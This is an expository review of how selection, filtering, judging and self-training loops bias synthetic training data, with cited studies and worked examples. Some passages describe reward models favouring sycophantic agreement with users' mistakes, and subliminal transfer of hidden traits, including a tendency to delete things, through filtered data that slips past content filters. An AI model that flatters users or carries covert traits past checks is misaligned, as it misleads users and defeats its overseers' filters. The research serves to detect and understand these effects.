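In an example adapted from the paper, half of a generator's answers agree with a user's mistake, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the mistake, but nine in ten of them score 0 and one in ten scores 3. Agreement therefore has the higher average score, 1 against 0.3.

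| Candidates per prompt | Selected answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 4% |

The average correctly predicts the direction of the change for small n, but it is wrong by n = 16 because most sets of candidates then include one of the rare excellent corrections. The reverse case is more worrying. If the rare high scores belonged to flattering answers, the ranker would appear to discourage flattery in a test of averages, yet best-of-64 would return a flattering answer 96% of the time.

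Average reward scores reliably show what selection will favour only under weak optimization, and even then they must be calculated for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues sampled 128 answers to questions in which the user had expressed a mistaken view, telling the generator to agree with the user in half of them and correct the user in the other half. Three open reward models scored agreement higher than correction, on average, for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-n to answers from a different generator, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, a split that an average over all prompts would have hidden.

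In this experiment, the simple averages predicted the direction of change. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the instruction to agree may also have made answers more encouraging or confident, and the team did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

A reward model can score agreement lower on average even when annotators prefer it more often than not. In the standard way of training a reward model, the average reward gap follows the average log-odds of annotators' choices, which gives rare but lopsided results a large influence. Suppose agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time in nine tenths of comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest. They win 54% overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so a reward model that fitted these preferences perfectly would give agreement the lower average score.

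### When raters want length or lists

Some of these preferences are justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones and that some prompts ask for a long answer. A ranker with no preference for length could therefore also be wrong. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes the error as assuming that people *always* prefer longer responses.

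The evidence suggests that people prefer longer answers only modestly, and only up to a point. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, people tended to favor the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. A ranker that gives a fixed bonus for every extra word would misjudge answers that differ greatly in length.

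The case for lists is stronger because annotators chose them in about two thirds of the training pairs where only one answer had a list, and people usually agreed with the reward models on the matched pairs. Whether a list suits the reader still depends on the question. For extra length, Fein and colleagues' test is a reasonable minimum: padding either answer should never make a wrong one beat a right one.

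Best-of-n can distort even a justified preference. Suppose readers prefer a list for 65% of prompts and prose for the other 35%, and the ranker cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Its most accurate policy is to always rank lists above prose. If 30% of the generator's answers contain a list, best-of-8 will return lists for 94% of prompts, including nearly all of those where readers prefer prose.

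## When one stage shares or depends on another's errors

People chain models partly so that one stage can catch another's mistakes. This fails if both stages make the same mistakes. Even a filter that makes no mistakes can skew the data, because it can keep only what the generator produces.

### How a filter can make an error more common

A *shared error* is a mistake that two stages tend to make on the same items. Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain careless slips and 20 repeat a popular myth. The table compares two filters that each keep 90% of the correct answers and 19 of the 40 wrong ones.

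| | Generated | Kept by a filter that misses both errors equally | Kept by a filter that believes the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Slips | 20 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Myth | 20 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Myth's share | 20% | 13% | 25% |

Each filter keeps 73 answers, 74% of them correct, so the two would score the same on an accuracy test, even though one makes the myth rarer and the other makes it more common.

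The difference grows with a second filter. Adding another filter that treats the myth as true raises the share of correct answers only from 74% to 75%, while adding one whose mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's raises it to 84%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A simple measure of shared error is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Counting only these questions keeps two accurate models from looking alike just because both are usually right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to answers from two public leaderboards. Among 349 models on one, pairs agreed on the wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected if they picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on the other, the figures were 60% and 33%.

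Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer both answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although neither company had disclosed a connection.

The random baseline is too low because test writers usually include tempting wrong options, so people would probably beat it too. Any mistakes in the answer key would also cause accurate models to be marked wrong on the same questions. Tempting errors are still a problem for a pipeline, since a filter may accept them for the same reason that the generator wrote them.

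Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If both are 80% accurate on questions with four options, they are both right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

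The team then asked nine LLM judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove this bias if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the generator.

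Kim and colleagues' results suggest how this happens. A judge that gets a question wrong marks the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, which inflates the scores of weaker models. It also marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong, so the strongest models score lower than they should.

### Two kinds of judge with the same blind spots

Both studies found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Using a different kind of model as the judge might avoid this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges that reason before answering. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models rated the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts.

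The researchers took each decision model's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven collections with graded ratings, and checked whether the LLM judges gave the same wrong rating. The judges did so in 96.0% of verdicts on Jev's errors and 86.5% on the Decider's. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%. These baselines come from how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label, so they already allow for habits such as strict marking.

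Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's confident errors, 72 were on items that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those items.

The overlap limits how much accuracy a team can gain by running a cheap judge first and sending its uncertain cases to an LLM. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with the three LLM judges, accuracy never exceeded the best single judge's by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The main benefit was lower cost, since the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models.

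### When a model checks its own answers

Some pipelines use the same model to write and grade answers, as the LLM-jp-4 team did with gpt-oss-120b. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested how well this works in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), using 37 models and nine sets of problems with known answers. They defined *verifier gain* as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the myth example, both filters have a gain of 14 points.

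The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of other models in its family, and usually largest when it checked those of models from other families. A checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already check their work while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If strong models do check as they write, their remaining errors are largely ones they cannot find by checking again.

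Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. Checking a solution to a mathematics problem or logic puzzle can be easier than finding it, whereas checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as giving one.

### Why more judges add little

A panel of judges has the same weakness. Suppose the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ. A panel of n judges then carries about as much independent evidence as

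n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.36 can never be worth more than 2.8 independent votes.

| Study | Judges | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Half of the mistakes on these items were incorrect "contradiction" labels, although that label was right for only 16.5% of items overall. A filter that required a unanimous vote would therefore let through errors skewed toward "contradiction".

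*SynthAVE* (2026) describes a pipeline that labels products for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between two judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

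A panel can still outperform each of its members, as SynthAVE's did, but Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel reliably better than the best single judge.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor a model that was trained on a related model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

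The score measures how much better students do with their related judge than on average across the two judges. If each of two students wins 60% of comparisons with its related judge and 40% with the other, each averages 50%. The score is 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than 50%.

The table shows the scores for a student trained on GPT-4o's answers and one trained on Gemini's, both starting from Mistral 7B.

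| Relationship between the generator and the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had learned from the judge's answers, and wrote new answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The generator had learned from the judge's answers, and answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| They belong to the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| They come from the same company but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

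The second and third rows add an intermediate model. The judge was used to train a Mistral model, which then generated the training data for a new student. The judge's preference was almost as strong as it was without the extra step. Someone who knew only that a Mistral model had generated the data would have no reason to suspect a connection with GPT-4o.

When the same model generated and judged, leakage scores for other pairs of students ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%, and they were close to zero whenever the pair was GPT-4o and Llama. The low score in the last row may also be partly due to the judges' age, because a less consistent judge has a weaker preference for either student.

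The score alone is not enough to tell which judge is right, so the team also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human verdicts on answers from GPT-4's student models and from other models. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student models' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other models' answers.

Style seems to explain part of the preference. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could barely identify which answers came from their students, so the preference did not come from recognizing them.

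These experiments concern evaluation, but a ranker makes the same kind of comparison when it selects training data, so it could favor outputs from a related generator in a mixed pool.

### Traits that a content filter misses

A filter can also miss a bias because no single item reveals it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student tended to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

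The teacher's preference passed to the student mainly when both started from the same model. Blank and colleagues propose that telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. In their account, a student that learns to reproduce those numbers shifts in nearly the same direction, and its preferences change too. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing, the effect almost disappeared.

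Different models represent the same ideas in different directions. Shifting OLMo 3 toward a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with that trait had written.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on LoRA, a form of training that adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about preferences when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. The figure before training was 8.9%.

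Within those limits, the effect extends beyond numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new training tasks, all using LoRA and a shared base model. The strength of the effect varied widely. In a summarization task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

Stages often share a base model, because teams commonly train a model on its own selected answers. Using a different base model does not guarantee that a bias won't pass between them. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which other kinds of filtered data carried a bias between model families. It also describes a method that spreads a trait without any biased text, by using a biased model to influence which ordinary preference pairs remain in the dataset.

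A filter can itself add bias through the examples it removes. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained teachers to favor deleting things, then used a keyword filter to remove every example that mentioned deletion. The filter discarded much more of these teachers' output than of the control teachers', which changed the mix of tasks that remained. Students still acquired some of the tendency, including students with a different base model, although the controls suggest that part of the change came from the training format. Checking the remaining examples one at a time would not reveal a bias caused by which examples were removed.

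### How rejection sampling favors easy problems

In *rejection sampling*, a team generates several answers to each problem and keeps only those that pass a check. Even with a perfect check, the resulting data depends on which problems the generator can solve.

Suppose a model attempts every problem four times and only correct answers are kept. A problem it solves 90% of the time yields 3.6 correct answers on average, while one it solves 5% of the time yields 0.2. If the collection contains equal numbers of both, the hard problems make up half the prompts but only about 5% of the kept answers.

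Making more attempts does not change that share if the team keeps every correct answer, because both numbers grow at the same rate. More attempts do help if the team keeps only one correct answer per problem. With four attempts, 19% of the hard problems have at least one correct answer, and they make up 16% of the dataset. With 64 attempts, 96% do, and the dataset is almost balanced.

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones causes a further problem, which *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models with easy and hard tasks. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones.

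| | Solved 90% of the time | Solved 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept, per 100 attempts | 81 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers kept, per 100 attempts | 1 | 9.5 |
| Share of kept answers that are correct | 99% | 32% |

The same checker produces nearly clean data for easy problems and mostly wrong data for hard ones. More attempts would fill the dataset with hard problems, but two thirds of their answers would still be wrong. If the checker shared the generator's errors, the data would be even worse, because the checker would be most likely to accept the generator's most common mistakes.

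### DART-Math

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in MetaMathQA, then a widely used dataset. GPT-3.5 had written new solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and a filter had kept only the solutions with the right final answer. The hardest level had the most problems in MATH, but 51.1% of them had no solution in MetaMathQA, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

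More attempts would probably have solved many of these problems. A model with only 7 billion parameters correctly answered more than 90% of a sample of MATH test problems at least once within about 100 attempts.

Tong and colleagues used that model to build two datasets in which a problem's difficulty no longer determined how many solutions it lost. For the first, they aimed to collect 40 correct solutions to every problem. For the second, they sought more solutions to harder problems, up to 192. They compared both with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 examples in each case. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

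| Model trained on the data | Ordinary | Equal numbers | More for hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two models weaker at mathematics gained three to five points, and the two stronger ones gained about one. Favoring hard problems slightly lowered scores on GSM8K, an easier test. Adding just one solution for each missing hard problem did little, which suggests that models need several examples to learn from such problems. With the extra sampling, the team generated about 150 million solutions, which took around 160 days on one A100 graphics processor.

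The check covered only the final answer, so a faulty solution could pass by luck. This matters most for hard problems. If a model solves a problem properly in 1% of attempts and reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in another 1%, half of the solutions kept for that problem will be faulty.

Newer pipelines that attempt every prompt the same number of times can still lose hard ones, as in the 2026 product-recommendation and safety-training examples.

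### When a ranker depends on its candidates

Recommender systems have a similar structure. Fast models called *nominators* each propose a few items from a huge catalog, and a slower ranker chooses among them. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) splits the total loss into two parts. The nominators' part is the gap in value between the best item in the catalog and the best nominated item, and the ranker's part is the gap between the best nominated item and the one it chose. If the best item in the catalog is worth 10, the best nominated item 7 and the chosen item 6, the nominators lost 3 and the ranker lost 1.

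In experiments on Amazon product data, the nominators caused most of the loss when there were few of them, and the ranker caused more of it as the number of nominators grew. Even poor nominators can supply a good item if there are many of them. When a tenth of the items are good, ten nominators that each pick one at random will include at least one good item about 65% of the time.

Hron and colleagues also proved that training nominators separately can fail no matter how much data the nominators have. In one of their examples, the first nominator can propose only item A, while the second must choose between B and C. The second can use only some of the items' features, and A looks like the opposite of C on those features.

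| Item | True value | Second nominator's prediction, trained on all items | Second nominator's prediction, trained on B and C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | – | – |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

When the second nominator learns that A has some value, its prediction for C falls, so it proposes B. C never reaches the ranker, so even a perfect ranker can do no better than 0.5. Training the second nominator only on its own items fixes this, but in another of the paper's examples that rule fails and training on all items works.

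The proofs and main experiments use simple linear models, and the team had no access to a working recommender. Still, the way of dividing the loss applies to any pipeline that generates candidates and then ranks them. It also gives a reason not to choose generators by average score alone, since a generator with a lower average may supply the only good answers to some prompts.

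## What happens when selected outputs train the next model

So far, each stage has acted on the data once. If a model trained on the selected data generates the next dataset, the same stages act again on output they have already shaped. For example, if the ranker favors lists, the next generator writes more of them, and the ranker then selects from that output.

Researchers call the harmful outcome of such a loop *model collapse*, but they define it in different ways.

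- Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, mean that the variance of the model's output shrinks towards zero.
- Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, mean that the model's long-run error is larger than its error at the start.
- Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, mean that a model trained on generated data performs worse than the model that generated the data.

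A model that always compares time to a river, but writes the comparison beautifully, has collapsed by the first definition but may count as improved by the other two. If a model's answers are varied but increasingly wrong, it has collapsed by the second and third definitions but not the first.

### How variety disappears by chance

Training each model on the previous model's answers can reduce variety even if nobody selects among those answers. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers is of some rare kind, and a team trains the next model on 1,000 answers drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the rare kind. In that case, if each model can write only the kinds of answers it was trained on, no later model in the loop will produce the rare kind.

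Shumailov and colleagues analyzed this process with a simple loop, which Qiao and colleagues restate. The loop fits a normal distribution to a sample, draws a new sample from the fitted distribution, discards the old one and starts again. The variance eventually falls to zero, which is collapse by the first definition, but this can take a long time. With 100 items per round, a typical run loses about 1% of the variance each round, and with a million items it loses about a millionth. In large datasets, chance is mainly a risk to rare kinds of items.

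Chance also has no preferred direction, whereas selection pushes the same way every time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the end state of a language model trained only on its own output, in which a single outcome remains. The probability that a given outcome survives equals its starting share, so a group with 12% of the data would take over in 12% of such loops and vanish in the rest.

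Xie and Hu define collapse more broadly, as a decline in performance when models train on more synthetic data. They list three sources of error that build up over the rounds: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. They also call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. This claim is too strong for selected data, because models improved in some of the filtered loops described below.

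Keeping the old data largely prevents losses by chance. Qiao and colleagues cite a proof by Kazdan and colleagues that when a loop adds each round's output to a pool that still contains the original data, the average variance levels off instead of falling to zero. With 100 items per round, it levels off at about 98% of its original value.

### When the same preference acts every round

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a loop in which selected outputs train the next model. One example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows four images for each prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from the users' favorites.

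Each round of the loop has three steps.

1. The current model produces K candidates.
2. A curator picks one of them. The chance of picking candidate x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K candidates, where r is the reward.
3. The next model trains on the picks alone and learns their distribution exactly.

With many candidates, the sum in step 2 is close to K times the average of e^r over the model's whole output. Selection therefore multiplies the density of x by

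e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

The average changes each round but is the same for every x, so after t rounds the density of x is proportional to its starting density times e^(t × r(x)).

This is the same formula as for RLHF, with the number of rounds t in place of the optimization strength β = 1/c, where c is the weight of the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The two results match when c = 1/t, so ten rounds of selecting preferred outputs have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.1, without anyone having to train a reward model or choose a penalty.

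Suppose answers with a list have a reward 0.5 higher than answers without one, and 30% of the first model's answers contain a list.

| Rounds | Odds of a list multiplied by | Share of answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 5 | 12.2 | 84% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% |

Using fewer candidates weakens the effect, because with K candidates no output can become more than K times as common in one round. In this example, the first round multiplies the odds by 1.44 with four candidates and by 1.26 with two.

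Repeated selection also reduces the variation in reward that it depends on. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. As low-reward outputs disappear, the variance shrinks and so does this guaranteed gain. In the long run, only outputs with the highest possible reward remain. This resembles collapse by the first definition, except that the variance of the *reward* vanishes, while outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. If the reward depended only on whether an answer contained a list, the final model would still write every kind of list that the first one wrote.

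The researchers tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them, selected using a reward. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes.

In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whichever class that was. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal. A ranker that scores for clarity or confidence could shift a dataset's topics in the same way, even if it isn't instructed to prefer any topic.

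### What real data changes

In another run, Ferbach and colleagues added real images in every round, so that selected images made up only a third of the training data. The ten classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose at first, then leveled off.

The list example shows why. Suppose 30% of real answers contain a list, and real answers make up a fixed share of the training data in every round. With many candidates, the loop settles at these levels.

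| Real data in each round | Long-run share of answers with a list |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 67% | 36% |

Selection raises the share and the real data pull it back towards 30%, until the two effects balance. The real data therefore keep the bias from growing indefinitely, but they don't remove it.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on the drift that holds when selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. With four candidates (K = 4) and 10% selected data, the KL divergence from the real data cannot exceed 0.41 nats. The limit does not apply to larger shares of selected data, although the loop may still settle, as it does in the table.

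Real data also pull the model towards their own mix, which may not match the target distribution. If a dialect is scarce in the real data, adding more of that data will not make it common. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, prove that curators whose preferences run against those of users can keep a model from converging on what users want, and that adding real data does not guarantee recovery.

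### How a filter can prevent collapse

Selection can also keep a model from getting worse. Feng and colleagues studied when filtered output can train a better model than the one that generated it, but they tested only single rounds of training, not loops in which each model's output trains the next.

Their proof covers questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, and suppose the filter keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a simple student model becomes perfectly accurate if

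p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If p is above this limit, the student learns the exact opposite of the truth. p is below the limit exactly when (1 − p)φ > pψ, meaning that right answers outnumber wrong ones among those kept. A filter that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones is therefore good enough for any generator that is wrong less than 75% of the time.

This condition applies to the dataset as a whole. In the earlier example of a filter that marked a myth as correct, 74% of the answers it kept were correct. A more flexible student model could still learn the myth if answers repeating it outnumbered the correct answers to the same question.

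Feng and colleagues then trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, which a computer can check exactly. The model got about 20% of them right to within 1%. A student trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the model itself, which is collapse by the third definition. When a perfect filter selected the training answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

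Much weaker filters also worked. The student caught up with the generator once the filter rejected a little under half of the wrong answers, rather than the three quarters required by the formula. The formula is probably too strict here because wrong numbers vary widely, whereas every wrong answer to a two-option question supports the same false conclusion.

In a second experiment, the team trained Llama-2-7B to summarize news using an eighth of a dataset's human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on every human summary in the dataset. Because the filter compared the model's summaries with the human ones, it brought a great deal of human information into the selection.

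In the same experiment, when Llama-2 kept the summaries it scored as most predictable, the resulting model outperformed the generator. Selection by Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. This seems to conflict with the finding of Lu and colleagues that models gain least from checking their own answers. But by selecting summaries, Llama-2 also selected which articles stayed in the training data, and Feng and colleagues suggest that it favored examples that were easy to learn. That helped over one round with little data, but over many rounds it could remove the difficult articles.

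### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi and colleagues studied this process over many rounds. Their proof covers linear regression, which estimates how strongly each input affects an outcome. The filter has its own estimate of these effects and accepts generated data points that are close enough to its predictions. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the model converges to the filter's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter filter speeds up convergence but does not change the estimate the model converges to.

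Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 8 and the filter's estimate is 11. Each round closes 30% of the gap between the model and the filter.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Long run | 11.0 | 1.0 |

A team that tested the model after round 3 would find it almost perfect and might well continue the loop, which would make the model worse. The long-run error is lower than the starting error, so the model has improved by the second definition. If the filter's estimate were 13, the long-run error would be 3, and the same loop would count as collapse.

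This result is compatible with the gains Feng and colleagues found. A filter can add information the generator lacks, which helps as long as the generator's errors are larger than the filter's. A single round may provide this benefit before the filter's errors matter.

Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. With the best filter, which was trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached a final FID (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) of 21.2. A generator trained directly on those 60,000 images scored 17.6. Without a filter, the images became much worse. With filters trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

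The best filter relied on the real images it had learned from, so this loop was largely an indirect way of using them. The team also had to fix a quota for each digit, because the digits that were easiest to generate would otherwise have dominated. Even with the quota, the filter rejected too many of the forms that were hard to generate.

The researchers also retrained a 135-million-parameter language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. Its scores rose and then leveled off. Here too, the filter compared each summary with a human-written one, a check that few pipelines have for open-ended text. Yi and colleagues note that language may have no single true model to converge to, which makes it harder to say what "biased" means for such a filter.

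### When the filter knows only part of the target

A filter can be accurate on some of the data but lack the information to judge the rest. Qiao and colleagues consider institutions such as hospitals and banks, which often cannot pool their records for privacy reasons. A hospital that treats mostly adults might check synthetic scans against its own records and reject accurate scans of children.

Qiao and colleagues analyze a theoretical loop in which a team never throws data away. Each round, the team fits a normal distribution to the whole pool, generates new items, and adds only those closest to a fixed point that stands for the local reference. The researchers prove that the pool's average moves to that point and its variance falls to zero. After t rounds, the variance is at most proportional to t^(−ψ), where ψ is larger for filters that narrow each batch more. This bound is a power law,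 so it falls quickly at first and then slowly.

The exponent comes from the shrinking influence of each new batch. If all batches are the same size, the batch added in round t makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool. The filter has removed a fraction ψ of the variance from that batch, so the pool's variance is multiplied by roughly

1 − ψ/(t + 1)

Multiplying these factors over many rounds gives a result proportional to t^(−ψ).

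For example, a filter that keeps the half of the items closest to the pool's average removes 86% of each batch's variance. If the team keeps its old data, the pool retains 14% of its original variance after 10 rounds and 2% after 100. If the team replaces its data every round, the variance falls to 14% after one round and 0.3% after three. Keeping old data therefore only slows this kind of collapse, whereas it prevents collapse by chance.

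The original data lose their influence because their share of the pool shrinks each round, to only about 1% after 100 rounds. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, real data make up the same share of every round, and their influence never weakens. Storing the original dataset does not preserve its influence in this way if a team adds only selected output to it.

The proof assumes normally distributed data and a single fixed point of attraction, so Qiao and colleagues also tested the idea with image generators. They divided real images unevenly among ten parties, used each party's images as a local reference, and ran ten rounds. The table compares the final FID (lower is better) for three ways of selecting images.

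| Selection | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 96 |
| Closest to the average of the local images | 116 | 87 |
| Using a reference built from all parties' data | 71 | 69 |

On CIFAR-10, the local filter did worse than no filter, and a separate measure of variety was 0.35, compared with 0.48 for random selection. On faces, the filter did better than random selection. The researchers suggest this may be because even a skewed set of faces contains most of what faces have in common. Filtering also helped when each party held a representative sample. The training pool contained no real images, so these tests do not show how much a stored set of real images would have slowed the decline.

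### Alternating between two preferences

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that a loop can preserve two groups of outputs if curators switch at random between two rewards instead of always applying the same one. For each choice, the curator uses the first reward with probability q and the second otherwise. "Collapse" here means that the model concentrates on a narrow set of outputs.

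Suppose each reward strongly favors a different group. Even if the first group has become rare, its members win nearly every time the first reward applies, as long as some are among the candidates. They then make up about a fraction q of the next dataset, so the group recovers.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each choice has a very large number of candidates, and the next model learns the selected data exactly.
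- The outputs that score near the top on one reward are entirely separate from those that score near the top on the other, and the first model produces both.
- All other outputs become rarer in every round.
- Each reward gives the other group much lower scores.

The last assumption determines how closely the final mix follows q. Suppose each reward scores every member of its own group at least 2 points above any member of the other group, and curators use both rewards equally often. The first group's share then ends up between 42% and 58%. With a gap of 1 point, the range widens to 21% to 79%. If the gap is 2 points but curators use the first reward for only 10% of choices, the proof no longer rules out the first group disappearing.

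The number of candidates, K, also matters because selection can make an output at most K times as common. If a reward that favors one group of outputs is used in a fraction q of choices, and the other reward never selects that group, each round can multiply the group's share by at most qK. With four candidates and a reward used 20% of the time, that limit is 0.8, so the group would shrink every round, however strongly the first reward favored it.

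Falahati and colleagues tested two rewards on CIFAR-10, each favoring one class of image. They report the entropy of the final images, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the classes. The table expresses this as the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy.

| How often the less-used reward applied | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 |
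| 10% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 3.0 |

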